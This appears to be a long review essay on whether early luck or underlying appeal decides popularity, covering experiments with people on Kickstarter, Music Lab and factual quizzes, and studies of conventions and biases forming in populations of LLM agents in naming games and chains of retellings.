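All of these markets were artificial. *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) describes four experiments on real websites in which van de Rijt and three colleagues gave early success to people chosen at random and then observed what happened to them.

Researchers took 200 unfunded projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and donated to 100 of them. Of those 100, 70% went on to receive money from someone else, compared with 39% of the rest. The lucky projects averaged 2.49 later donations and the others 1.11. On Epinions, a product review site, the researchers gave a "very helpful" rating to a random selection from 305 new reviews that they had judged to be good. Two weeks later, the selected reviews averaged 14.9 positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 for the rest.

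Researchers gave an award to some of the most productive 1% of Wikipedia editors. Time's *This Is What Actually Predicts Success* reports that 40% of the recipients later received another award from a fellow user, compared with 31% of the editors the researchers gave nothing. On the petition site Change.org, the researchers added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions.

The petitions provided the weakest evidence. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later noted that the extra signatures had not significantly changed how fast people signed. They repeated the test with 400 petitions that they had written themselves to be closely alike. This time, petitions that started with more signatures attracted more new ones. But the effect was small, and their article on the experiment, *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior*, concludes that visible signature counts may play only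 a minor role in whether a campaign succeeds.

These experiments establish cause and effect better than any record of past successes could, because the researchers chose the recipients at random. The projects, reviews and editors were of comparable standing at the start, so the experiments show that luck can produce different outcomes among equals, but not that it can overcome a difference in merit.

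Larger gifts did not help much more than small ones. In another Kickstarter trial, 32% of projects attracted further funding when the researchers gave nothing, 74% when one donor gave 1% of the target, and 87% when four donors gave a combined 4%. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), the university's announcement of the results, also reports that twice as much funding did not bring twice as much success. If returns diminish at every level, the process resembles the weak feedback in Gottfried and Grosskinsky's model, where the effect of early luck eventually disappears. The experimenters doubted that cumulative advantage could produce extreme inequality without an underlying difference in quality or position.

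### Popularity or position on the page

The main criticism of Music Lab concerns the ranked experiment, which produced its most dramatic results. Popular songs in that experiment had high download counts and also appeared at the top of the page. People pay more attention to the top of a list whatever is in it, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from copying other listeners and how much from the songs' position.

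Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tried to separate the two. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look through 100 science stories and recommend the ones they thought important. One group saw the stories without vote counts, in a new random order for each person. The researchers used this group's choices to estimate how appealing each story was and how likely people were to look at each position in the list. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. Multiplying a story's appeal by the visibility of its position gave the number of votes it should receive without influence from the crowd. The researchers could then compare this number with the actual votes when they displayed the counts.

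The counts mattered, but less than appeal or position. Stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes, relative to expectation, as stories with the lowest, while the ratio was three for appeal and four for position. Showing counts made the results more unequal, as in Music Lab, but not significantly less reproducible. When the list order was fixed, the correlation between the votes in two parallel groups was 0.87 without counts and 0.90 with them. When the story with the latest vote moved to the top, the correlation was 0.78 without counts and 0.63 with them. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had found that list order could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had attributed to social influence.

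Hogg and Lerman had only two parallel worlds for each arrangement, compared with eight in Music Lab, so they could easily have missed a moderate rise in unpredictability. The drop from 0.78 to 0.63 may be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Participants also rarely saw high counts. They saw stories with counts in the top quarter of the range only 165 times, compared with more than 76,000 times for the bottom quarter.

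Some of their results also suggest that counts do more than direct attention. Among people who opened the full text of a story, 50% recommended it when there were no counts, and 66% did when there were. This differs from what Krumme and colleagues found for songs, perhaps because people were recommending stories to others rather than choosing something for themselves.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about position. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues in which the ranking of the items affected unpredictability more than the popularity signal did. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues from theory that visible popularity need not make a market unpredictable if the site ranks items by quality.

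This criticism weakens the claim that people in the ranked experiment were imitating one another. Early luck still mattered there, because earlier downloads determined the order of the songs in each ranked world. A song that got ahead by chance gained from its lead whether later visitors trusted its download count or just saw it first. The criticism does not apply to the unranked experiment, where positions were random and the counts still raised unpredictability from about 0.45 to 0.8 percentage points. It also does not apply to Macy and colleagues' survey, which presented the statements in random order.

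Epstein and colleagues tried a different way of separating position from popularity. They asked 549 people to vote for their favourites among computer-generated pictures of hybrid animals, shown in either a ranked list or a loose cloud. Visible votes increased inequality and unpredictability in both layouts. In several of the worlds with visible votes, participants came to favour underwater creatures with no eyes, nose or head, which happened in no independent world. The cloud did not entirely separate position from popularity, though, because pictures with more votes were larger and tended to be near the centre.

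One attempt to repeat Music Lab, run by Antenore and colleagues in a supervised computer laboratory with only ten songs, found no effect of social influence. Epstein and colleagues attribute the result to the short list, since participants had time to try every song and did not need the counts to decide where to start. They add that supervised participants are less distracted than people browsing at home. Salganik and colleagues had anticipated the point about the short list in 2006, when they suggested that the number of songs probably needed to be much larger than the number each person listened to.

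However, a short list does not always protect against luck. Macy and colleagues' participants did not have to search, since the survey showed them every statement, yet early luck still strongly influenced which party supported each one. They had few settled opinions on these issues, and the colours showed them where their party stood.

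## The view that merit wins in the end

Arnout van de Rijt, who helped run the Kickstarter and Wikipedia experiments, is also the main defender of the view that leads gained by luck fade. Van de Rijt accepts that people are more likely to choose an option when others have chosen it, but argues that this influence is usually too weak to sustain a majority for the worse option. If 90% of earlier choosers picked the worse option, fewer than 90% of the next ones will, because some people trust their own judgement. Later choosers then see a smaller majority and feel less pressure to follow it, and the process repeats until the better option is ahead.

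For this to work, the pull must be weaker than one for one at every majority, not just at large ones.

Van de Rijt's example shows how long a correction can take. Only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95% of the early choosers did. Suppose people arrive in groups of 100, and everyone in a group sees the same running percentage of people who have chosen the worse option. The share of each group that chooses it is then halfway between 15% and that percentage.

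| Group | Worse option's popularity on arrival | Share of the group choosing it | Popularity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 54% | 35% | 51% |
| 7 | 51% | 33% | 49% |

Most people in the third group choose the better option, but the worse one stays ahead in the running total until the seventh group has chosen. A researcher who stopped after 500 people would have recorded a win for the worse option.

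### Six earlier studies

Van de Rijt reanalysed six studies in which an option had become more popular than its quality warranted, usually because the researchers had arranged it. The table compares the popularity people saw in several of these studies with what they then chose.

| Choice | Earlier choices for the popular option | Next choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
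| Matching lines, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing an urn, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing an urn, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures against under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter projects, four donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar in it against wine without | 88% | 17% |

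The first two rows come from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Participants said which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing five to eight actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors 37% of the time, which van de Rijt points out is not a majority. If a unanimous crowd cannot win over half of the newcomers, a smaller one presumably can't either. A single correct answer from someone else cut conformity to 9%. Asch's 37% is also towards the high end of the 133 conformity studies in a review that van de Rijt cites.

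Most of the other rows are weaker evidence. When everyone so far has chosen an option, its share can only stay level or fall, so a drop from 100% to 66% is little evidence of what would happen to a majority of 60%. A 90% majority can also shrink without disappearing, because the marginal majority effect can hold it at, say, 58%. In the petition, Kickstarter and same-wine comparisons, neither option was better, so they measure how strongly people copy, not whether quality can overcome copying.

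The urn experiment tests information cascades directly by recreating the situation in which a rational person should ignore their own evidence and copy others. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) used one urn with more blue balls and another with more red ones, in a ratio of either five to four or six to three. A die roll selected the urn. Twenty or forty people each drew a ball in private and then guessed the urn in turn, seeing every earlier guess. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

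Cascades began in all 322 sequences, as the theory predicts, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25. In 84% of cases, the person who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the break gave later players real information. Goeree and colleagues found that when a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it more than 21% of the time, whereas a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Groups therefore tended to move toward the correct answer, but slowly, since nearly four in five broken wrong cascades formed again around the same wrong answer. Players gave their own ball more weight than was rational, which revealed information that fully rational players would have kept private. Stronger evidence made cascades much more durable. In one extra session, where a ball matched its urn three times in four, 28 of 30 cascades held.

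### Music Lab's second half

Van de Rijt also divided the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the songs' popularity ranking in each half with their ranking in the independent world. In the unranked experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, with an increase in all eight worlds. In the ranked experiment, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, with an increase in seven. Hashemi and colleagues later repeated this test and confirmed the result for people, but generally did not find it among LLM agents.

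A few hundred downloads make a noisy sample, so even people who saw no counts would not have reproduced the independent ranking exactly. Van de Rijt calculated that samples of the same size from the independent world would have given correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 in the second half. By that standard, correction was almost complete in the unranked worlds but further from complete in the ranked ones.

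Copying may itself have helped the best songs recover. The first visitors had no download counts to guide them, so many never tried the best songs. Later visitors could start with songs that others had downloaded, and these tended to be good.

The follow-up experiment with inverted counts also supports this view. It swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs, which favoured the less appealing song in 20 pairs. In all 20, the better song gained ground afterwards. Van de Rijt thinks that even the top song, which the inversion had put at the bottom of the list, regained its dominance over the song that replaced it. In one world, the top song led by 99 to 58 in later downloads, but in the other it led by only 75 to 74, which is effectively a tie.

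None of this contradicts Salganik and colleagues' finding that a song's share of downloads varied between worlds. Van de Rijt makes a claim about the order in which songs finish, and accepts that copying can make a slightly better song vastly more popular. Social influence could therefore still affect how popular a hit becomes, even if it doesn't affect which song finishes first.

### A longer experiment

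None of these studies ran until popularity had stopped changing. Van de Rijt therefore recruited 5,068 people through Mechanical Turk and asked each to make seven choices between two options. The options included household objects, wallpaper, modern art, song fragments, film stars running for president and ideas for helping the environment, and one choice was a visual puzzle with a correct answer.

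A control group chose without seeing any counts, and 31% to 41% of them picked the less popular option in each pair. In the main condition, the site displayed a false history in which this option had 100 to 138 choices and the other had seven to nine, giving the less popular option about 93% of the total. The site then added each real choice to the totals. About 3,457 people answered each question in this condition, roughly five times as many as visited each Music Lab world.

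The first 100 people chose the worse option about half the time, and the next 100 somewhat less often. After that, most people chose the better option in all seven pairs. Over the whole run, the worse option received between 34% and 43% of real choices, close to its share in the control group. By the end, the better option was ahead on every question, even counting the false votes.

This is much stronger evidence than the older studies provide, because the majorities had to pass through every level between 93% and 50%, and none got stuck. But Van de Rijt kept only pairs with a clear favourite, with gaps in appeal of about 18 to 38 percentage points. He looked for pairs that people found hard to choose between, but also needed to know for certain which option was better. Early luck would be more likely to determine the winner if the options were closer in appeal.

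### What "quality" means

In this work, the better option is the one that at least half of people would choose if both options were equally popular or if they saw no popularity counts. Van de Rijt states that this option need not have greater merit or be true. Researchers can use the definition to test whether a crowd settles on an option its members would not have chosen on their own, but not whether the members' own choices would have been right.

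In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt asked people whose wife Helen of Troy was. Of those who answered alone, 63% chose Agamemnon, though she was married to Menelaus. Agamemnon is therefore the higher-quality answer by van de Rijt's definition. A crowd that "self-corrects" would converge on it, so popularity can drift back towards independent appeal while moving away from the truth.

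Options can also be ranked in order of appeal without their popularity being proportional to it. This matters for online ratings, where a product's average score is supposed to reflect how much people like it. According to *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (2025), a rating system that fails to correct itself may have several possible outcomes, or just one, which differs from the average that independent raters would give. In the second case, the score is wrong even though luck has no lasting effect.

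### Difficult questions

Frey and van de Rijt tested groups on factual questions about art, geometry, history and similar subjects, each with two possible answers. In the laboratory, groups of 10 to 14 people answered one after another. On the 25 questions that most people got right alone, the majority of a group was correct in 179 of 200 cases when members couldn't see each other's answers, and in 160 of 200 when they saw running counts of earlier answers.

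Individuals, however, were more accurate with the counts, even though the wrong answer won in more groups. Someone who would have guessed wrongly gains by copying a group that is mostly right. But if the first few people are wrong, copying spreads their mistake to others who would have answered correctly, and the whole group may fail.

An online version extended the sequences to 100 people. On easy questions, the groups eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, a mistaken early majority persisted even after 100 answers, according to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020). This fits Frey and van de Rijt's logistic model. At one strength of influence, an 81% majority for the wrong answer can last if 40% of people would answer wrongly on their own, but no wrong majority can last if only 30% would.

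The counts also influenced people more as they grew. A given proportion of earlier answers had about 1.6 times as strong an effect, in log-odds, on the second 50 people as on the first 50. This makes a mistake that survives the early stage harder to correct.

Luck sometimes led groups to the correct answer. On questions that most people got wrong alone, independent groups of 100 reached a correct majority only 9% of the time, compared with 30% for groups that saw vote counts. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes may have prompted later voters to look at the problem differently. The figures are uncertain because there were few such questions, but they show that lock-in on the less appealing answer can be an improvement.

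### Why the experiments disagree

Lock-in did not appear in van de Rijt's long experiment, appeared almost everywhere in Macy and colleagues' survey of political parties, and appeared for some of the factual questions but not others. Gelastopoulos and colleagues, including van de Rijt, reanalysed all three to see whether the marginal majority effect could explain the difference. For each question, they estimated M, the jump in choices when an option edges ahead, and d, the gap in appeal between the options. They counted a question as showing lock-in if the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run.

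Lock-in occurred on 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, and on only five of the other 26. The condition worked better in practice than the theorem guarantees. But even where M was greater, the less appealing option won just 103 of 280 runs, and on the other questions it won eight of 249.

The three experiments differed in both quantities. Van de Rijt's pairs had moderate to large gaps in appeal and, at most, a moderate jump at the halfway point. Macy and colleagues' statements mostly had small gaps, and showing participants only which party was ahead made the jump large. The factual questions varied in both. Their jumps were largest in geometry, smaller in art and smallest in visual puzzles that needed no prior knowledge, which suggests people follow a majority when they don't trust their own judgement. The jump also tended to be small in matters of taste, where other people's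 preferences are a poor guide to one's own.

The explanation is convincing for these experiments but less reliable for forecasting. Gelastopoulos and colleagues mostly used the same data to estimate M and to check for lock-in, and a test on separate data gave only moderate support. Some of the runs they counted as lock-in might also have corrected themselves later, particularly those on factual questions, where runs had at most 100 people. When the gap in appeal between options is very large or very small, the gap alone predicts the result fairly well. M improves the prediction most when the gap is between 20 and 35 percentage points.

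### Network effects, hidden options and punishment

Van de Rijt's argument does not apply to cases with hidden options, punishment or network effects, the feedback in Arthur's model that makes a product more useful as adoption grows. Van de Rijt thinks these constraints, rather than a general urge to copy, explain most of the lasting success of inferior products and ideas.

Another condition in the long experiment tested the effect of hiding unpopular options. Each participant could choose only between the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. This time, the worse option locked in for two of the seven questions, the ones about presidential candidates and environmental ideas.

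Suppose the worse option has 90% of past choices. Of the next 100 people, about 81 will see only that option, one will see only the better option, and 18 will see both. If 54% of those 18 choose the worse option, it receives about 91 of the 100 choices and its lead grows. If all 100 had seen both options and 54% had chosen the worse one, its lead would have shrunk. A slight tendency to follow the crowd can sustain a near-monopoly when most people never see an alternative.

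A ranked list is a milder restriction, because neighbouring items get nearly equal attention and a good song can climb one place at a time. Van de Rijt takes the ranked Music Lab worlds as evidence that such lists often still lead people to the better options. A feed that shows only its few most popular posts would be closer to the condition that produced lock-in.

People can punish those who disagree with the group even when they copy each other only weakly. In the wine study, tasters did not follow the fake ratings closely enough to sustain them, but in a later phase participants publicly criticised people whose ratings differed from the group's. Van de Rijt reanalysed only the first phase, so the result shows how people rate wine before anyone has criticised their ratings.

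Excluding network effects matters most for conventions. A name in a naming game is useful only if others use it too, so an agent gains nothing by sticking to its own preference.

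## The view that the models' own biases decide

Agents running on one model share their biases. Given the same instructions and the same memory, each has the same probability of choosing each name. Their choice between two equally good names may therefore depend less on luck than it would in a crowd of people, whose biases differ and partly cancel out.

A shared bias can decide the outcome even if it is too small to notice in a single agent. Suppose every agent, choosing alone, picks the name M over the name Q 51% of the time. Among 24 agents, M is ahead after everyone's first choice in 46% of replays and Q in 38%, with ties in the rest. Among 10,000 agents, M is ahead in about 98%. If agents then copy whichever name is more common, the larger population will nearly always settle on M without needing early luck, even though M is no better than Q.

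In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play the naming game. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet as a name, populations systematically settled on "A", which single agents also overwhelmingly chose. More surprisingly, the researchers found that a population can favour one name even when single agents show no preference.

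### How the naming game works

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classic rules of the Naming Game, which involve no AI. Every agent starts with an empty list of words. At each step, the computer picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker proposes a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener's list already contains that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it.

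At first the lists fill up with different words. Then some words spread, and finally one takes over quite suddenly. In a population of N agents where anyone can meet anyone, the number of encounters before one word takes over grows as N^(3/2), so four times as many agents need about eight times as many encounters. The rules treat all words alike, so each has the same chance of taking over.

In the game with LLM agents, the computer again picks two agents at random, but both now choose a name at the same time from a fixed set. Each agent's prompt describes a game between two players, who each gain 100 points if their names match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt lists the allowed names in a freshly shuffled order. It also includes a record of up to the last five encounters the agent took part in, showing what the agent chose, what its partner chose and how many points the agent scored.

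The points exist only as numbers in the prompt, and agents earn them by agreeing within a pair. The prompt does not mention a wider population. If the whole group ends up using one name, it does so without any agent aiming for that.

### A preference that appears only in groups

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested three versions of Meta's Llama model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly in populations of 24 agents choosing a name from ten letters. Populations using three of the four models settled on a shared name by about round 15, and those using the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

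Some letters won much more often than others, whereas each would win about one run in ten if all were equally likely. The favourites differed between models. The order of the list cannot explain this, because the computer shuffled it every time. Single agents running on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 already favoured some letters in their first choice, before they had any memory. Single agents running on Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference, but their populations had favourites too. The evidence for these two models is weaker, with only 20 and 27 runs spread over ten letters.

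A version with two letters, Q and M, gives a cleaner test. For all four models, agents with empty memories made thousands of first choices that were consistent with an even split, but populations favoured one letter. To find out why, the researchers examined how a Llama 3.1 agent's choice depended on its first two encounters. The table compares each history with its mirror image, in which Q and M trade places. An unbiased agent would have the same percentage in both columns.

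| What has happened to the agent so far | Chance that it now picks M | Chance that it picks Q in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| Matched on this letter | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Chose the other letter, but its partner chose this one | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Matched on the other letter, then met this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Chose this letter and met the other, then chose the other and met this one | 84.8% | 45.1% |

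In their first two choices, agents pick the two letters about equally often, with a slight edge for Q. A preference for M appears after mixed experience. An agent that has failed with both letters goes back to M 85% of the time, but when the letters in its memory are swapped, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the third choice is M 56% of the time. Other agents therefore encounter M more often, match on it more often and become more likely to choose it themselves.

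Mixed experience matters because the agents' first reactions would not produce a winner. If every agent repeated its name after a match and took its partner's name after a mismatch, two mismatched agents would swap names, and the totals would never change. Agents come close to this rule after one encounter. The population can settle on one name largely because agents with longer memories depart from the rule in favour of M. Testing a single agent with an empty memory does not detect this tendency.

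### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, used four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B. Agents chose between two words with social meaning instead of two letters. The study used eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young".

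Running thousands of live agents would have been very expensive, so the researchers simulated them. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers obtained the model's probability of choosing each word for every one of these memories. Each simulated agent then looked up the probability for its memory and drew a word. In an earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared simulated agents with live ones. In one test of 64 memories, the probabilities differed significantly in four cases, about what chance would produce. Simulated and live populations also favoured the same words to a similar degree.

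The researchers ran 1,000 replays with 24 agents for each model and pair. They found that interaction could change a preference in three ways, each of which occurred in both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations:

- Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations settled on "Mexican" more often than that leaning alone would suggest.
- Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
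- Single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

In the classic naming game, interaction can enlarge a fixed leaning that agents already have, but it cannot create or reverse one. Interaction can create or reverse a leaning only if the leaning changes with the agent's memory, as it does in the table for Q and M.

Models also differed in how strongly their populations favoured a word. With 24 agents, Llama populations settled on the same word in almost every replay, while GPT-4o populations had only mild favourites. Qwen agents were close to neutral on every pair when choosing alone, but their populations' preferences ranged from weak to strong.

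Flint and colleagues call the word that wins more often the "strong" word and the other the "weak" word. The names are misleading if they suggest quality, since a match on either word earns 100 points and a population would score just as well by agreeing on the weak one. A word is strong because of how the model responds to particular memories. The strong word often differs between models, which would be surprising if it were strong because it was better. Between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi-4 populations settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settle on "his", even though single agents have nearly the same tendencies on all four models.

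The strong word is not always the more common one either. "American" must appear far more often than "Mexican" in the models' training text, yet "Mexican" wins. Flint and colleagues think the biases probably come from a mix of the training text, the later training that makes models safer and more helpful, and the wording of the prompt, but they could not separate these causes.

### Why large groups are more predictable

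The outcome also depends on how many agents take part. A single GPT-4o agent has no preference between "African" and "White". The table shows how often GPT-4o populations of different sizes settled on "African".

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

These are the figures in the published paper. The 2025 version had 62.6% for three agents and the same figures for the larger groups.

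In a group of three, one or two chance matches can fill everyone's memory with the same word, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. In a group of 1,000, hundreds of pairs meet in the first round, and some happen to match on each word. These chance matches largely cancel out, leaving the bias that all the agents share. In groups of intermediate size, either word can win, and some groups use both for a long time before one does.

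Tanaka derived a formula for this change from luck to bias. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability of using each of two names. A speaker draws a name according to its probabilities, and the listener's probabilities move a fraction α of the way towards that name. A small bias, h, tilts the odds of what speakers say. In a population of N agents that starts out evenly divided, the favoured name wins with probability of about

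1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

Suppose α is 0.5 and h is 0.01, which would turn an even chance into 50.25%. With eight agents, the favoured name wins 54% of the time, only slightly more often than by chance. With 800, it is practically certain to win. The change happens at around α/h agents, which is 50 in this example.

Luck matters less in large populations because a single message barely changes the average opinion. It also matters less when speakers send several names at a time, since a larger sample represents their leanings better, and more when listeners react strongly to each message. Experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported several related predictions, including that the number of encounters needed for agreement grows roughly with the square of the population. But the formula assumes that the bias stays the same throughout, so it can explain why a leaning grows stronger in large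 groups but not why the leaning would reverse.

In Flint and colleagues' simulations, every population above a certain size settled on the strong word, if it settled at all. That threshold was two agents for Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen populations choosing between "Black" and "White". Nobody could have predicted these thresholds from the behaviour of a single agent. Size can also affect which word the group favours. Llama populations switched from "straight" to "gay" only when they had at least six members.

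Some large populations never agreed. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", both words stayed in use because the agents' responses pushed the population away from agreement on either one. The pattern might also depend on the game's very simple format, but it persisted when agents exchanged short explanations of their choices. The researchers have not yet tested whether reversals also persist when agents do this.

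To explain why large populations were so predictable, Flint and colleagues worked out what would happen in an infinite one, where luck plays no part. They tracked the share of agents with each possible memory, which changes according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term accounts for agents that leave memory k, and the second for agents that acquire it.

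For some pairs of words, agreement on the weak word is unstable in this calculation, so even a population that reached it would drift away. For others, agreement on either word is stable, just as an influence curve can cross the diagonal from above in two places. In the 2025 version's calculations, both agreements were stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and with Phi-4. The strong word wins in these cases because every population starts with empty memories, and the agents' responses from there lead towards it. A large population that began with the weak word in most memories could stay with it, so the finding that one word always wins applies to populations that start with empty memories.

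### The dispute over training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the program used in the original naming-game experiment made agreement trivial, and that the models might simply be repeating text about such games from their training data.

The first objection concerns a rule in the experiment's code. After two agents match on a name, the rule cuts each agent's list down to that name, as in the classic naming game, and this makes another match on it more likely. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the rule is a standard part of the game. They added that it explains how two agents come to agree, but not how pairs that have agreed on different names all end up with the same one. Most importantly, the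 rule treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M beats Q.

That last point is convincing, and the later study makes the objection less important. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, a match only adds an encounter to an agent's memory, and both words remain available. The objection applies more strongly to De Nobili and colleagues' experiment, in which the model only answers yes or no when asked whether to add a word to its list. After a yes, the program itself deletes the other words from both agents' lists.

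The second, more serious objection is that the agents could be acting out what they learned in training about coordination games, in which players do best by making the same choice. An observer could not tell this apart from a convention forming spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Disguising the names would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game.

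Flint Ashery and colleagues made several replies:

- Knowing the game does not tell an agent which name to choose. They had picked a game with interchangeable options partly for this reason.
- The models thought they were playing against one partner. When the researchers asked each model five times whether it faced a single player or a population, every answer was a single player. If agents rigidly followed the advice to stick with their first success, different pairs would get stuck on different names.
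- Agents did not always stick with an established name. A committed minority could change it, and Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned a weak name without any such pressure.
- A model can recognise a game without using that knowledge to play it, though they accept that this is difficult to test conclusively.
- In other well-known games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, LLMs behave neither like typical people nor like players who know the game.

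Barrie and Törnberg established that the models know about coordination games, but not that this knowledge guided their choices. They asked the models about the game as a whole, whereas an agent in the experiment only has to name its next move. Even so, their objection makes agreement alone poor evidence that LLMs form conventions the way people do. The reply about sticking with the first success does not fully answer the objection, because a model could also have read that players should change their choice after a failure.

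Later experiments weaken the objection but do not remove it. Tanaka's prompts offered no points or other rewards, yet agents still came to agree, so they did not need to recognise a payoff table to do so, though they might still have recognised a naming game.

The bias towards particular names is much harder to explain this way. Research on coordination games gives no reason to expect M to beat Q, or "her" to win with one model and "his" with another. Something in each model's training presumably causes these preferences, as the model-bias view would predict. The dispute therefore matters more for whether LLM agents can stand in for people than for who wins among the agents.

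Barrie and Törnberg cite research suggesting that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts, so humans can also learn how they are supposed to play. This makes the comparison between LLMs and people less clear. To settle the question for LLMs, Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have encountered, or controlling exactly what a model learns from.

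### Style in chains of retellings

Writing style is another way to test the model-bias view. If texts with very different origins become more similar as agents rewrite them, the most likely cause is the model, because nobody rewards agents for writing alike.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this with chains of agents. The first agent received a text written by a person and passed on its own version, the next agent rewrote that version, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers used 20 starting texts, six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times and measured the length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity of every version.

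To find out whether the texts were heading for the same place, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × starting value

Differences between the starting texts survive in full if s is 1 and disappear if s is 0. For values in between, repeating the process would move every text towards I/(1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor, and 1 − s measures how strongly it pulls. Suppose I = 8 and s = 0.2 for difficulty, measured as the years of schooling needed to understand the text. A text that starts at 20 years ends at 12, and one that starts at 5 ends at 9, so both move towards the attractor at 10.

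Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, but this is a weak requirement, since any s between −1 and 1 meets it. The strength of the attractors is more informative. Toxicity had the strongest ones, and almost all texts quickly became non-toxic. Texts kept more of their original variation in length, difficulty and positivity. They converged most when agents had to continue them and least when agents had to rephrase them, presumably because continuing a text leaves an agent freer to follow its own tendencies.

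GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral's Mixtral made them longer. Extra training to follow instructions also shifted some attractors, which is further evidence that attractors depend on the model.

As in the naming game, the results of one step poorly predicted the results of many. When agents took inspiration from a text, one of Mistral's other models at first produced less toxic versions than the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps Llama's versions were much less toxic than the Mistral model's.

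With both Llama 3 models, the positivity of the texts split into two clusters instead of converging on a single value. A straight line fits this pattern poorly, and either the starting text or an early accident could determine which cluster a chain joins. A model could therefore strongly influence style, and luck could still affect the outcome.

In a chain, each agent works from only one text, so texts do not compete. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, studies networks in which texts do compete. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which 879 people and a number of AI agents, placed on five-by-five grids, repeatedly selected a story, changed it and shared the result. A later version, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, expanded the experiment to 1,363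 people and 7,865 AI bots.

In the first experiment, AI-only networks began with more varied stories than the human or mixed networks, and independent human raters found those stories more creative. Over time, however, the mixed networks became more diverse than the AI-only ones, partly because the AI agents retained little from the original stories. This fits the idea that a model's own tendencies replace what it receives. But separate AI-only networks might still settle on different themes by chance.

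## Do AI agents copy more than people, and correct less?

Music Lab's download records survive, so researchers can give AI agents a similar task and compare their choices with people's. Hashemi and colleagues did this with 13 models. Seeing earlier recommendations generally moved the agents' choices further from independent appeal than it had moved people's, and popularity did not reliably return toward that appeal. But the difference was small for the most capable models, and the agents' task differed from the original in several ways.

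### Music Lab with AI agents

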